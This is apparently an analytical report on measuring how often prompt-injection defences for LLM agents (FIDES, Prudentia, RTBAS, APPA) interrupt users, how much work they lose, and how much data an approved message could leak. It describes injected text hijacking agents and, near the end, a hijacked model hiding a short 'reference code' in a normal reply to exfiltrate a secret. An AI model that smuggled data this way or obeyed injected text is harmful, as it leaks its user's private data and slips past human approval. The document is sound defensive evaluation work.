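Labels alone remove between a fifth and a third of the prompts without reducing task completion. Basic and Basic-IFC have identical completion rates and standard deviations with every model, which suggests that the researchers scored the same traces under both rules. If so, the difference in prompt counts isn't due to chance, even though the counts for GPT-5 vary a lot between repetitions (standard deviations of 14.3 and 13.3 prompts).

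With GPT-5, FIDES and Basic-IFC require almost the same number of approval prompts, but FIDES needs them on fewer tasks. The gap between TCR@∞ and TCR@0 gives the share of tasks that needed at least one prompt, which is about 21 tasks per repetition for FIDES and 28 for Basic-IFC. FIDES averaged about two prompts on each of these tasks, compared with 1.4 for Basic-IFC, possibly because it completes more of the tasks in which the agent has to read untrusted text and then act several times. A user who wants fewer interruptions overall might see no difference between the two designs, but one who wants to leave the agent unattended would prefer FIDES.

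With GPT-5, Prudentia clearly does best. It completes 72.7% of the tasks with no prompt and 79.5%, almost its full completion rate, when allowed one prompt per task. The paper's headline claim that Prudentia reduces the load by up to 1.9 times compared with FIDES refers to o4-mini. With GPT-5, the ratio is 5.7 using the reported loads, or about 4.8 using the load implied by the TCR@k values. With o3-mini, the two loads are so close that the difference could be chance, although Prudentia still completes nine percentage points more of the tasks without a prompt.

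Kolluri and colleagues infer each component's effect from the results on different types of task. On data-independent tasks, where the agent never needs to open a variable, Prudentia's TCR@0 is up to 25% higher than that of FIDES, which they attribute to planning. On data-dependent tasks, Prudentia's load is up to 2.5 times lower, which they attribute to the choice between endorsement and approval. All four models are older than GPT-6.2 Sol, which Kim and colleagues used in November 2026. Prudentia's gain grew so much with GPT-5 that the older results are probably a poor guide to its effect on current models.

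### A low load with fewer completed tasks

GPT-4o is the exception. With that model, FIDES has by far the lowest load and the highest TCR@0, but it completes 56.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.2% for Basic, or about 15 fewer tasks per repetition. Prudentia completes slightly more than FIDES but requires three times as many prompts, contrary to the paper's finding that Prudentia has a lower load than every baseline. Kolluri and colleagues explain that reasoning models handle hidden variables and quarantined queries better, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

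FIDES does better than Basic-IFC on load, TCR@0 and prompts per completed task, but Basic-IFC completes more tasks when one prompt per task is allowed. Its TCR@1 is 66.6%, compared with 54.6% for FIDES. A user willing to answer one question per task would get about 12 more tasks done with Basic-IFC.

### No prompts on WASP

Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark that tests browser agents against prompt injection on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Its 84 test cases combine 21 attacker goals with only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. Clicking, typing and most kinds of navigation counted as consequential, so Basic needed 1.0 to 3.65 approval prompts per task, depending on the model and site. Prudentia needed none with any of the four models. No attack succeeded against it, and it completed 50.0% to 85.4% of the tasks, compared with 25.0% to 72.9%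 for Basic.

The WASP result is weaker than it appears because both user tasks are data-independent: the agent can comment on a post or upvote it without reading what other people wrote. Prudentia replaces user-written text with variables and leaves buttons and text boxes visible, so the context stays trusted throughout. FIDES can do the same, and the researchers left it out of the comparison because they expected similar results. The result shows that hiding untrusted text can remove every prompt from simple browser tasks, but it doesn't test how the agent chooses between endorsement and approval, since these tasks never require that choice.

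### The cost of planning

Prudentia prompts users less often than FIDES but uses more computation. With o4-mini, it averaged about 39,900 input tokens (the units of text a model processes) per AgentDojo task, compared with 10,600 for FIDES and 3,700 for Basic-IFC, when each suite is weighted by its number of tasks. It also took 9.2 turns per task, compared with 5.5 for FIDES, so users probably wait longer. Prudentia issued 17.6 fewer prompts than FIDES per repetition and used roughly 160,000 extra input tokens for each prompt avoided.

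The monetary cost is small. More than 80% of Prudentia's input tokens with o4-mini were repeated text, which models process at a lower price by reusing stored work. The researchers estimated prices only for GPT-4o, where the weighted average is 4.6 cents per task for Prudentia, 2.1 for FIDES and 0.8 for Basic-IFC. They did not try to reduce these costs, but suggest calling the planning tool in parallel with other tools or training the instructions into the model. A few cents per task is a low price for avoiding a prompt if that saves someone even a minute. With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia cost more than FIDES and produced more prompts.

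### Prompts on failed tasks

Leaving out failed tasks can hide much of the user's effort. With GPT-5, Basic failed about 27 tasks per repetition and Prudentia about 19. If a person had answered two prompts on each failed task, the total would be about 106 prompts for Basic and 46 for Prudentia. Basic would then require about 2.3 times as many prompts as Prudentia, instead of 7 times as many. The true totals are unknown because the published tables don't include prompts from failed runs.

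An evaluator can fix this by giving the simulated person a stopping rule, such as ending the run when the agent repeats a failed call for the second time. The total should then include all prompts from both failed and completed tasks. If Ana had stopped the hotel task after two prompts, her total would rise from four to six, and the average per completed task from 1.0 to 1.5. Kim and colleagues report approval requests per completed task, but it is unclear from their definition whether requests from failed runs count. Anyone who reports this measure should state which runs it includes.

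### Low counts from doing less

If Ana's agent had failed to make the three bookings, its HITL load would have dropped from four to one. Dividing by the number of completed tasks does not fix this, because the average would also have dropped, from 1.0 to 0.33. Kim and colleagues' strictest sandbox, which makes files read-only and blocks most network access, needed zero approvals per completed task but completed only 5 of 267 Terminal-Bench runs (1.9%). Their labelled shell needed 0.4 approvals per completed task and completed 67.8% of runs.

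An evaluator can instead combine the TCR@k values, whose denominator includes every task, into a single cost. Suppose each failed task costs as much as c prompts, and no completed task counts for more than c. Replacing TCR@∞ with 1 in the identity, and stopping the sum at k = c − 1, gives the average cost per task:

Cost(c) = Σ (1 − TCR@k), over k = 0, …, c − 1

A task that the agent completes with v prompts adds v to the total, up to the limit c, and a failed task adds c. With c = 5, Ana's five tasks cost 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 prompts in total, and failing the bookings would raise this to 11. Applied to the published AgentDojo figures, the formula gives these costs per task:

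| Model | Cost of a failed task, in prompts | Basic | Basic-IFC | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| | 2 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| | 5 | 2.01 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 2.16 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| | 2 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| | 5 | 1.91 | 1.79 | 1.45 | 1.09 |

With GPT-4o, FIDES is best only if a failed task is no worse than a single prompt. If a failed task counts as two prompts, FIDES ties with Basic-IFC, and if it counts as five, FIDES is the worst of the four. With GPT-5, Prudentia is best in every row. The right value of c depends on the work, since failing to upvote a post matters less than failing to pay a bill, so an evaluator should publish the whole TCR@k curve and let readers choose c. Comparing prompt counts on the tasks that both designs complete is a useful second check, though it requires results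 for each task.

### An endorsement counts the same as one call

If Ana endorses the email that lists the three bookings, her HITL load falls from four to two, although the agent makes the same bookings. This may affect Prudentia's best result. With GPT-5, about seven completed tasks per repetition needed a prompt, and the reported load is also about seven, or about one prompt per task. Either endorsements or single approvals would produce this pattern, and the published results don't separate the two.

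The simplest fix is to report endorsements and approvals separately. A more informative one is to keep the original label alongside the new one after an endorsement. The software then checks every later call twice, using the new label to decide whether to allow the call and the original label to record whether it would have failed without the endorsement. For the to-do list, both methods would show ten permitted actions, with one prompt for endorsement and ten for individual approval. These counts would show both how many fewer prompts the user had to answer and how many actions nobody reviewed.

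Prompts also differ in how much a person has to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* treats the breadth of an approval and the information shown with it as separate design choices. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAUTH, in which the user approves a task description once and software checks that every value in the later calls is consistent with it. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance and has to approve each call instead, they must confirm the balance and then the computed payment, neither of which they specified. An evaluator could count the values or measure the amount of text that a person has to check at each prompt. By that measure, endorsing a long email might take more effort than approving two payments.

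In *APPA*, fixed code rather than the model determines which remedies the policy allows when a call fails its check, and each approval covers one exact call. The paper's evaluation omits AgentDojo, partly because that benchmark's tasks mostly involve reading something and then acting once towards a single goal. Kolluri and colleagues' results support that criticism. With GPT-5, even Basic, which asks before every consequential action, needed more than one prompt on only about nine of the 97 tasks. A ten-item to-do list is therefore unusual on this benchmark, and measuring how many prompts endorsement saves, or how many unreviewed actions it permits, would require longer tasks.

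## Measuring what is lost when nobody approves, and which prompts were needed

A prompt count measures how often an agent interrupts a person, but not how much work the interruptions make possible. To find that out, an evaluator can run the same agent twice on the same tasks. In one run, the software blocks every call that fails its policy check. In the other, it lets all of those calls through, as if a person had approved them. The difference is the work lost when nobody approves:

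loss without approvals = completion rate with failed checks allowed − completion rate with failed checks blocked

When everything is allowed, Ana's agent completes four of her five tasks. With blocking, it completes only the two that needed no approval, and the invoice and the three bookings fail. The loss is two tasks, or 40 percentage points, and avoiding it takes four prompts.

### Running the comparison

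The model, labels, policies, instructions and step limit must be the same in both runs. Neither run should contain attacks, because letting through every call that fails the policy check would also let the attacker's calls through. Costa and colleagues compared the two settings under attack, and FIDES with GPT-4o completed more workspace tasks with blocking (64.0%) than without it (56.1%). Blocking probably kept some injected text from diverting the agent, which hides part of the utility lost to the policy on ordinary work.

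TCR@0 estimates the blocked result from the allowed run by discarding every task with a failed check. A separate blocked run also captures what the agent does after a refusal. The two methods give similar results on AgentDojo, where FIDES with GPT-4o completed 51.7% of tasks in Costa and colleagues' blocked runs and Kolluri and colleagues report a TCR@0 of 50.3%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the unprotected agents' scores differed by almost ten points between the two studies.

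A proof in *APPA* also suggests that recoveries will be rare. Once a call fails because its label is too restrictive, further reading cannot make it pass, since reading only adds restrictions. The agent has to change the call or get help from outside the conversation. On command-line tasks, where an agent can often try a different command, the two methods differed by about five points, so both are worth running.

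Chance also affects the result, and Costa and colleagues' experiments allow an estimate of how much. One of their agents hides untrusted data in variables and cannot open them, so its context stays trusted and blocking should make almost no difference. Its completion rate in the four suites still changed by up to 2.9 points with GPT-4o and up to 5 points with o1, in both directions. A gap of that size in a single suite is therefore weak evidence that the policy reduced utility.

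An overall gap can also hide changes in both directions. If blocking breaks four tasks but happens to help with two others, the net loss is only two. Publishing each task's success rate in each setting avoids this problem.

### FIDES with checks off and on

Costa and colleagues' 2025 results with GPT-4o show how much the loss depends on the agent's design. "Plain" is an agent that tracks labels but can't hide data. The last row weights each suite by its number of tasks.

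| Suite | Plain, allowed (%) | Plain, blocked (%) | FIDES, allowed (%) | FIDES, blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| All 97 tasks | 81.9 | 40.8 | 61.0 | 51.7 |

With blocking, the plain agent lost 61 points in banking and 73 in Slack, because reading untrusted text even once disabled most of the actions it needed afterwards. FIDES lost 12.5 and 16.2 points in the same suites. The plain agent lost nothing in travel, because many tasks there use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no data reaches the wrong reader, and data never reached the wrong reader in that suite.

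FIDES's small losses are partly misleading. Even with every check off, it completed 21 points fewer tasks than the plain agent, because GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden data. No approver can recover those tasks. The total cost of a secure design therefore has two parts:

total loss = (plain allowed − secure allowed) + (secure allowed − secure blocked)

The first part is the cost of the design itself, and the second is what approvals could recover. The split changes a great deal from model to model:

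| Model | Plain, allowed (%) | FIDES, allowed (%) | FIDES, blocked (%) | Cost of the design (points) | Recoverable by approvals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 61.0 | 51.7 | 20.8 | 9.3 |
| o1 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 61.6 | 3.1 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 57.1 | −6.6 | 21.8 |

The GPT-5 figures come from Kolluri and colleagues and use TCR@0 instead of a blocked run, so they are best compared with each other, not with the rows above.

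The utility lost by hiding data almost disappeared with o1, and with GPT-5, FIDES completed more tasks than the plain agent, while the loss from blocking more than doubled. GPT-4o often failed the tasks that needed approval anyway, so blocking made little difference to its results. A model that can finish those tasks loses more when blocked. A growing gap between allowed and blocked runs can therefore mean that approvals have become more useful, and doesn't show that a design has become worse. Better planning can shrink the gap again. Prudentia, also using GPT-5, loses only 7.3 points.

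### Three causes of loss

A task can fail under blocking for three different reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | Example from Ana's agent | What would recover the work without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids the task | An email lists the bookings to make, so untrusted text has to decide the actions | A looser policy, such as allowing fixed-format answers |
| The model misuses variables | The agent opens an invoice that the quarantined model could have read, then can't pay it | A better model or better instructions |
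| Labels spread too far | After reading Dmitri's email, the agent can't book Ana's usual car, which has nothing to do with him | Removing the email from the context before that step |

Costa and colleagues manually reviewed the tasks that FIDES failed when running GPT-4o and found that most failures were intended effects of its policy. In many banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details, which the policy is meant to stop. Other failures came from model errors. In one Slack task, the agent fetched the list of channels even though the user had already named the right one, and the untrusted list then restricted what the agent could do. In other tasks, it mixed up the names of its variables.

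The task categories give a rough way to separate the causes without reading every trace. In banking and Slack, FIDES with o1 completed 56.2% and 54.3% of tasks under blocking. In those suites, 56% and 57% of tasks are not data-dependent, so most of the uncompleted tasks were probably ones that the policy forbids. In Workspace, o1 lost about five of the 40 tasks to blocking, but only two are data-dependent. On average, then, at least three tasks per run were lost because of the model's choices or labels that spread too far.

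An evaluator has to look at individual calls to tell those two causes apart. For each task that succeeds only when failed checks are allowed, the evaluator can remove the restricted text from the context just before the first blocked call and let the model continue. If the model usually proposes the same call, the text made no difference and the label had spread too far. If the call changes, the evaluator checks whether another plan could have completed the task while keeping that text hidden. The model chose badly if such a plan exists; otherwise, the policy forbids the task. The test needs several attempts per call because the model's output varies.

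### Needed and needless prompts

The same test sorts prompts. A prompt is needed if the task can't be done within the policy, and needless if the restricted text had no influence on the call or the agent could have avoided reading it. Of the four prompts in Ana's example, the three for the bookings were needed, because the email determined what to book. The one for the invoice was needless, since the quarantined model could have extracted the payment details. (Under a policy that also checks arguments, the invoice prompt would be needed too.)

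Counting the two kinds of needless prompt separately is useful because they affect the person differently. When a label has spread too far, Ana has to approve a car booking that Dmitri's email could not have affected. After enough of these false alarms, she would learn to approve prompts without reading them. When the agent opens an invoice unnecessarily, hidden text in it may have influenced the payment the agent then proposes, so Ana should check that payment carefully, even though a better plan would have avoided the prompt.

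Whether a prompt was needed also depends on which kinds of permission a person can grant, since one endorsement could replace the three booking prompts. An evaluator should therefore define those kinds before judging which prompts were needed.

### Hiding irrelevant text with a screener

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, tackled labels that spread too far. Their system does not give the whole conversation one label. Before each step, it works out which parts of the conversation matter:

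1. The software divides the history into regions, each with its own label.
2. A screener picks the regions that are relevant to the next step.
3. The software joins the labels of those regions and blanks out every region whose label is more restrictive than the result.
4. The planning model sees only what is left and proposes a tool call.
5. If the joined label satisfies the tool's policy, the call runs. If not, the user decides.

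When Ana asks for her usual car, the screener should leave out Dmitri's email. The software then blanks it, and the booking goes ahead without a prompt.

A mistake by the screener can't let restricted text get past the label check, because the planning model never sees the blanked regions. The user gets needless prompts if the screener picks too much, while the model lacks information and may fail the task if it picks too little. An attacker's text could still cause either problem by affecting which regions the screener picks, since the screener has to read everything.

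The researchers built two screeners. One is a second language model told to act as a judge and list the relevant regions. The other is a small neural network that estimates relevance from attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of a model's input affected its output. They trained the network on 40 AgentDojo test cases, so its results on that benchmark may be somewhat inflated. In the banking suite, the judge raised the average cost per task from 1.5 cents to 3.2 cents, the attention screener raised it to 2.8 cents, and both roughly doubled the running time.

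On AgentDojo, Zhong and colleagues did not simulate a user. The software skipped any call that failed its check, so there were no matching runs with those calls allowed, and no count of prompts. With GPT-4o and no attacks, utility was 10% lower with the judge and 7.4% lower with the attention screener than for an undefended agent. In travel and workspace, both versions did better than the undefended agent, by 5% on average. Slack was much worse, at 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention screener. Many Slack tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it, which the researchers consider unsafe without a person's confirmation. By their account, much of the Slack loss therefore comes from the policy, and a screener can't remove it.

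The Slack figures are worse than the 47.6% that FIDES reached with the same model, but the two teams labelled the data differently and gave the tools different policies, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better.

### A count of confidentiality prompts

The same paper includes one of the few published counts of necessary and unnecessary confidentiality prompts. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks for three simulated services: 12 for the payment app Venmo, 12 for flight booking and 13 for shopping on Amazon. Each task starts partway through a conversation that may already contain private data, such as a passport number or past orders. The researchers manually identified the tool calls that would disclose private data and therefore needed the user's confirmation. They compared their screeners with an agent that always asks and one that never asks but hides all private data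 from the model.

| Method | Tasks with a needless prompt | Tasks with a missed prompt | Tasks completed if the user refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, hide all private data | 0 (0%) | 19 (51%) | 35% |
| Always ask | 11 (30%) | 0 (0%) | 0% |
| Judge | 3 (8%) | 4 (11%) | 40% |
| Attention screener | 6 (16%) | 4 (11%) | 43% |

(The paper gives the errors as rates, and multiplying by 37 gives the task counts.)

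The paper's table is more reliable than its prose for these numbers, because the prose swaps the definitions of the two errors. It describes a false positive as an undetected leak and a false negative as an unnecessary warning. The table uses the normal meanings, since it gives a false negative rate of zero for the agent that always asks, which can't miss a prompt. The prose also gives that agent's rate of needless prompts as both 30% and 29%, while the table gives 29.7%, or 11 of 37.

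The percentages understate both errors because each is a share of all 37 tasks, not just the tasks where that error was possible. An agent that never asks misses every needed prompt, so its miss rate implies that 19 tasks needed a prompt and 18 did not. Always asking produced a needless prompt on 61% of the tasks that needed none, the judge on 17% and the attention screener on 33%. The two screeners each missed 21% of the needed prompts. These rates assume that no task counts towards both errors.

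When this system misses a prompt, it withholds the data instead of leaking it. For example, if the screener wrongly decides that a credit card number is irrelevant to a booking, the software blanks the number, and the booking goes ahead without it and probably fails. In a design that leaves the data visible and relies on a classifier to flag when approval is needed, the same error would release the data without anyone's approval. Comparisons should therefore count the two kinds of miss separately.

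The user refuses every request in the blocked runs and allows every request in the allowed runs. In the blocked runs, the agent that always asks completes no tasks, while the screeners still complete 40% and 43%, because some of the work needs no private data. The judge comes close to a human expert here and loses only one of 15 tasks, a flight search that had wrongly picked up the label of the user's booking history.

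When the user allows everything, always asking completes 91% of the 37 tasks. The text also reports 83% with the judge as screener, 75% with the attention network as screener, and 83% when always asking. These three figures appear to cover only the 12 Venmo tasks discussed in the sentence before them, since the 83% for always asking would otherwise contradict the overall 91%. Subtracting 40% from 83% would therefore mix two sets of tasks and give a meaningless loss.

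The researchers also checked whether the label on each tool call named exactly the right categories of private data. This matters because a user may be happy to share a card number with an airline but not a social security number, so even a needed prompt can mislead the user if it lists the wrong categories. The judge's labels were right 70% of the time. The attention screener's were right 57.3% of the time, barely better than the 56.7% achieved by assuming that every call discloses everything.

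With only 37 tasks, all written by the team that built the system, the difference between three and six needless prompts could easily be chance. The drop from 11 to three is more convincing. The method would also work on a larger set of tasks, since it needs only a hand-made record of which calls should trigger a prompt.

### What other systems measured

Few other systems have comparable counts. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks both against a separate policy for each tool. Prompt Flow Integrity, another design that hides untrusted text from the planning model, asks the user to authorise uses of untrusted data in tool calls and plans. Kolluri and colleagues list both among the systems whose developers mainly measured completion without approvals, and give no prompt count for either. They say defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce completion by up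 to 30%. For FIDES with GPT-4o, the total loss calculated above is also 30 points, and approvals could recover less than a third of it.

GAAP, which asks before a data item goes to a new recipient, averages 1.5 requests per task, but that figure combines necessary and unnecessary requests. An evaluator could separate the two on the 20 tasks for which GAAP's developers fixed the permitted recipients in advance.

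*SPA* compares runs with and without label checks. The planning model writes a complete plan, which the software checks before any tool runs. If any tool call would break a rule, the software rejects the plan and ends the request, without telling the model why or letting it try again. There is no approval step, so there are no prompts to count. On AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks with the checks off and 29.0% with them on. In a version of the benchmark where later requests reuse earlier results, it completed 62.5% without the checks and 35.3% with them.

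That 24-point loss on AgentDojo is far larger than the nine points FIDES lost with GPT-4o, mainly because SPA requires trusted arguments as well as a trusted decision. It therefore rejects many plans that pass a tool's output on to an important action. Checking plans in advance adds to the loss, because a forbidden step in any branch gets the whole plan rejected, even if that branch would never have run. If a person could approve rejected plans, some of the prompts would concern actions that were never going to happen.

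*APPA* instead tries to recover when a call fails its check. The software lists the permitted ways forward, which may include an approval, a tool that strips out sensitive data, or a disposable branch. A branch is a copy of the conversation in which the agent can read untrusted text without affecting the original. A support agent could open a public bug report in a branch, return only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component, and discard the rest. The report's text never enters the main conversation, so that conversation's label need not change. The agent must be in the branch before it reads the report, because nothing can later remove the restriction that reading it places on a conversation.

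The researchers tested this on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office workflows, some of which contain attacks. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of runs. Without branches the figure fell to 56.5%, and without the list of remedies it fell to 35.0%. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. With two other models, APPA completed 89.5% and 90% of runs. Control agents without enforcement completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of their runs. Enforcement with recovery therefore lowered the completion rate by only a few percentage points.

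Those results probably overstate APPA's performance, since its developers designed the workflows to exercise its features. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark by other developers, it completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, again with no successful attacks. The headline results for both benchmarks do not include the number of approvals. Some Bench-Corp tasks, such as a large wire transfer, require approval, though not necessarily from a person. The 88% is therefore not a completion rate without approvals and is not comparable to TCR@0.

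Branches also carry a risk that completion rates and prompt counts don't measure. The fixed format limits what a branch can return, but an attacker who controls the bug report can still make the branch return the wrong severity level. If the deployment treats that answer as trusted, the agent avoids a prompt by accepting a small amount of outside influence that nobody reviews.

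## Bounding the leakage of a single approved release

Ana gives one approval for a one-word reply to Dmitri and one for a long email, although the email can carry far more of her private data. An evaluator can compare the two using quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures leaks in bits. It treats a release as a channel from a secret to whatever an outsider can observe, so it applies to a language model as it does to any other program.

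### A release as a channel

Suppose Dmitri asks whether Ana is free on Friday, and she approves a reply of "yes" or "no". The secret X is the entry in her calendar, and the output Y is what Dmitri observes. The channel is a table of P(y | x), the probability of output y when the secret is x. The theory assumes that Dmitri already knows this table and the probability P(x) of each possible calendar entry.

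| Ana's Friday (x) | P(x) | Chance of "yes" | Chance of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Board meeting | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital appointment | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

This channel is deterministic: each secret always produces the same output. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) describes such a channel as sorting the secrets into groups, one for each possible output. The observer learns only which group the secret is in. A "no" tells Dmitri that Ana is at the board meeting or the hospital, but not which. A language model may phrase the same answer differently each time, so its rows would contain several fractions that add up to 1. The definitions below also cover that case.

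The output has to include everything the observer can tell apart, so an evaluator who counts only the text may understate the leak. If the agent can send either of two replies in any of 60 minutes and Dmitri sees the time, the channel has 120 outputs instead of two.

### Shannon leakage and guessing in one try

The older measure of leakage uses Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a value:

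H(X) = Σ P(x) × log₂(1/P(x)), over all x

Shannon leakage, also called mutual information, is the entropy of the secret before the release minus the average entropy that remains after it:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Ana's calendar entry has an entropy of 1.5 bits. A "yes" identifies the entry, and a "no" leaves two equally likely entries, which have an entropy of 1 bit. Each reply has probability one half, so the remaining entropy averages 0.5 bits and the Shannon leakage is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

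Smith called this the emerging consensus in 2009 and then showed that it can badly misjudge the risk of an attacker guessing the secret. His argument compares two programs, shown here for a random 64-bit key. Program A prints the whole key if its last three binary digits are all zero, and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last nine binary digits.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
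| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Shannon entropy remaining | 55.83 bits | 55 bits |
| Chance of then guessing the key in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ (about 36 million billion) |

Program B has slightly higher Shannon leakage than program A, but program A reveals the entire key an eighth of the time, while program B leaves it practically unguessable. Shannon leakage is an average, and program A's average is lowered by the other seven eighths of cases, in which it reveals almost nothing. The expected number of guesses is also misleading, because it is enormous for program A even though the first guess succeeds one time in eight.

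Smith therefore starts from the guess itself. The vulnerability of a secret is the chance that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try, which means picking the most likely value. After a release, the attacker picks the most likely value given the output, and the chances average out over the outputs:

V(X) = max P(x), over all x

V(X|Y) = Σ max P(x) × P(y | x), taking the maximum over x for each y and adding over y

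Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the chance improves:

min-entropy leakage = log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) )

Each bit of leakage doubles the attacker's average chance of success. Before Ana's reply, Dmitri's best guess is "free", which is right half the time. Afterwards he is right three quarters of the time, so his chance has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the leakage is 0.58 bits. The new measure gives 61 bits for program A and 9 for program B, which matches the actual risk much better.

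### Gain functions

Min-entropy leakage measures only the risk from a single guess at the whole secret, which doesn't cover every attack. Program C always prints all but the last three bits of the key. Its min-entropy leakage is also 61 bits, because the attacker again has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the key. Smith points out that the two programs still pose different threats. An attacker who can try several keys would prefer program C, because only eight candidates remain. If one wrong key sets off an alarm, program A may be more dangerous, because the attacker knows when the program has revealed the key and can wait until then to try it.

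Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, dealt with such differences by making the attacker's aim part of the definition. A gain function g(w, x) gives the benefit of making guess w when the secret is x. The attacker chooses the guess with the highest expected gain, and the leakage is again the logarithm of an improvement factor:

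V_g(X) = max Σ P(x) × g(w, x), adding over x and taking the maximum over w

V_g(X|Y) = Σ max Σ P(x) × P(y | x) × g(w, x), computed for each y in the same way and then added over y

gain-function leakage = log₂( V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X) )

If the gain is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, this is min-entropy leakage. To allow eight tries, w can be a set of eight keys, with a gain of 1 if the real key is among them. Program C then leaks 61 bits, because the attacker is certain to succeed. Program A leaks 58, because the attacker still succeeds only about one time in eight. Other gain functions can reward a guess that is close to the secret, or that gets part of it or some property of it right. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends the approach to an attacker who wants to guess any randomised function of the secret.

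### Capacity

These measures depend on how likely each secret is, which an evaluator rarely knows. Capacity removes that dependence by taking the worst case over all distributions. For min-entropy leakage, the worst case has a simple formula, called min-capacity:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ max P(y | x), taking the maximum over x for each y and adding over y

The formula follows from the definition of vulnerability. No P(x) is larger than V(X), so replacing each P(x) in V(X|Y) with V(X) cannot decrease the total. Dividing by V(X) leaves the sum in the formula. If all secrets are equally likely, the replacement changes nothing, so the leakage reaches this maximum.

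Suppose the output has N possible values. Each value's maximum probability is at most 1, so the sum is at most N and the min-capacity is at most log₂ N bits. In a deterministic channel, every possible output has some secret that always produces it, so each maximum is 1 and the capacity is exactly log₂ N bits. An evaluator can therefore find the capacity by counting the outputs, without knowing the secret's distribution or anything about the program that chose the output.

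Min-capacity also limits the other two measures. For any gain function without negative values, the same replacement shows that the attacker's expected gain can't grow by more than the same factor. Shannon leakage never exceeds min-capacity either. With N possible outputs, Shannon leakage is at most log₂ N bits, because the entropy of the output can't be higher than that. For a deterministic channel, the highest possible Shannon leakage equals the min-capacity, log₂ N, a match that Smith noted and thought might be a coincidence. The two can differ when the channel is randomized. If a program gives the right yes/no answer three quarters of the time, its min-capacity is 0.58 bits, but its Shannon leakage can't exceed 0.19 bits.

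All these bounds apply to averages over the possible outputs, and a single output can reveal much more. As in Smith's election example, suppose six colleagues each vote yes or no with equal probability, and Ana's agent releases only the number of yes votes. There are seven possible totals, so the capacity is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, and the chance of guessing all six votes rises from 1/64 to 7/64. But if the total is six, the release reveals everyone's vote. Smith considered a measure based on the most revealing output and rejected it because it would rate a password checker, which can confirm a correct guess, as badly as a program that prints the password.

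### Three approved releases

With these definitions, an evaluator can measure how much Ana lets through with one approval. Suppose her agent has access to a random four-digit PIN and a random 16-digit number, and an attacker wants to guess one of them. Before any release, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 10,000 for the PIN and 1 in 10¹⁶ for the 16-digit number. The last two columns give the highest chance the attacker could have after the release.

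| Approved release | Possible outputs | Capacity | PIN | 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no answer | 2 | 1 bit | 1 in 5,000 | 2 in 10¹⁶ |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 bits | 1 in 1,250 | 8 in 10¹⁶ |
| A 200-character message | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits | certain | certain |

Releasing the two short answers does not endanger the long number, even if an attacker controls the model. A yes/no answer can encode at most one bit of the number, and the attacker would still have almost no chance of guessing the rest.

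The number of possible outputs depends on details that are easy to overlook. If the agent can also send nothing, and the recipient notices, a yes/no answer has three outputs and a capacity of 1.58 bits. If the agent may select any combination of the eight options instead of exactly one, there are 256 outputs and the capacity is 8 bits.

A standard English keyboard produces 95 printable characters including the space, so each character in the message can carry log₂ 95, or 6.57 bits. A 200-character message can carry 1,314 bits, and allowing shorter messages adds less than a tenth of a bit. The 16-digit number has only 53 bits, so the bound is correct but provides no protection, because the message has room for 24 such numbers.

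Limiting the length helps only if the limit is very low. Nine case-sensitive letters and digits can encode the whole number. A hijacked model could write a normal reply about a meeting and add a nine-character "reference code", and Ana would have no obvious reason to refuse it. Even eight printable characters could raise the attacker's chance of learning the number to about 66%.

Capacity limits how much the worst possible sender could leak through a given message format. It doesn't estimate what a typical message leaks, since most real messages contain no hidden data. *L3M* (2026), an agent runtime that tracks information flows, also assumes the worst case. It counts an outgoing request at its full size because any byte could carry secret data.

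### Tightening the bound for free text

An evaluator who finds the 1,314-bit bound too pessimistic can restrict the message, restrict what the model reads, use knowledge about the secret, or measure actual leaks. The two restrictions guarantee a limit on leakage even when injected text controls the model, as long as fixed code enforces them. Knowing the secret's distribution helps less than one might expect, and measuring leaks doesn't guarantee a limit.

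A fixed template reduces the number of possible outputs. If Ana's agent can only send "I can meet on [day] at [time]", with five days and eight times to choose from, there are 40 possible messages and the capacity is 5.3 bits. The software has to reject everything else, since a hijacked model could ignore an instruction to use the template. Adding a 50-character field for an optional note would add 328 bits and remove almost all of the template's benefit.

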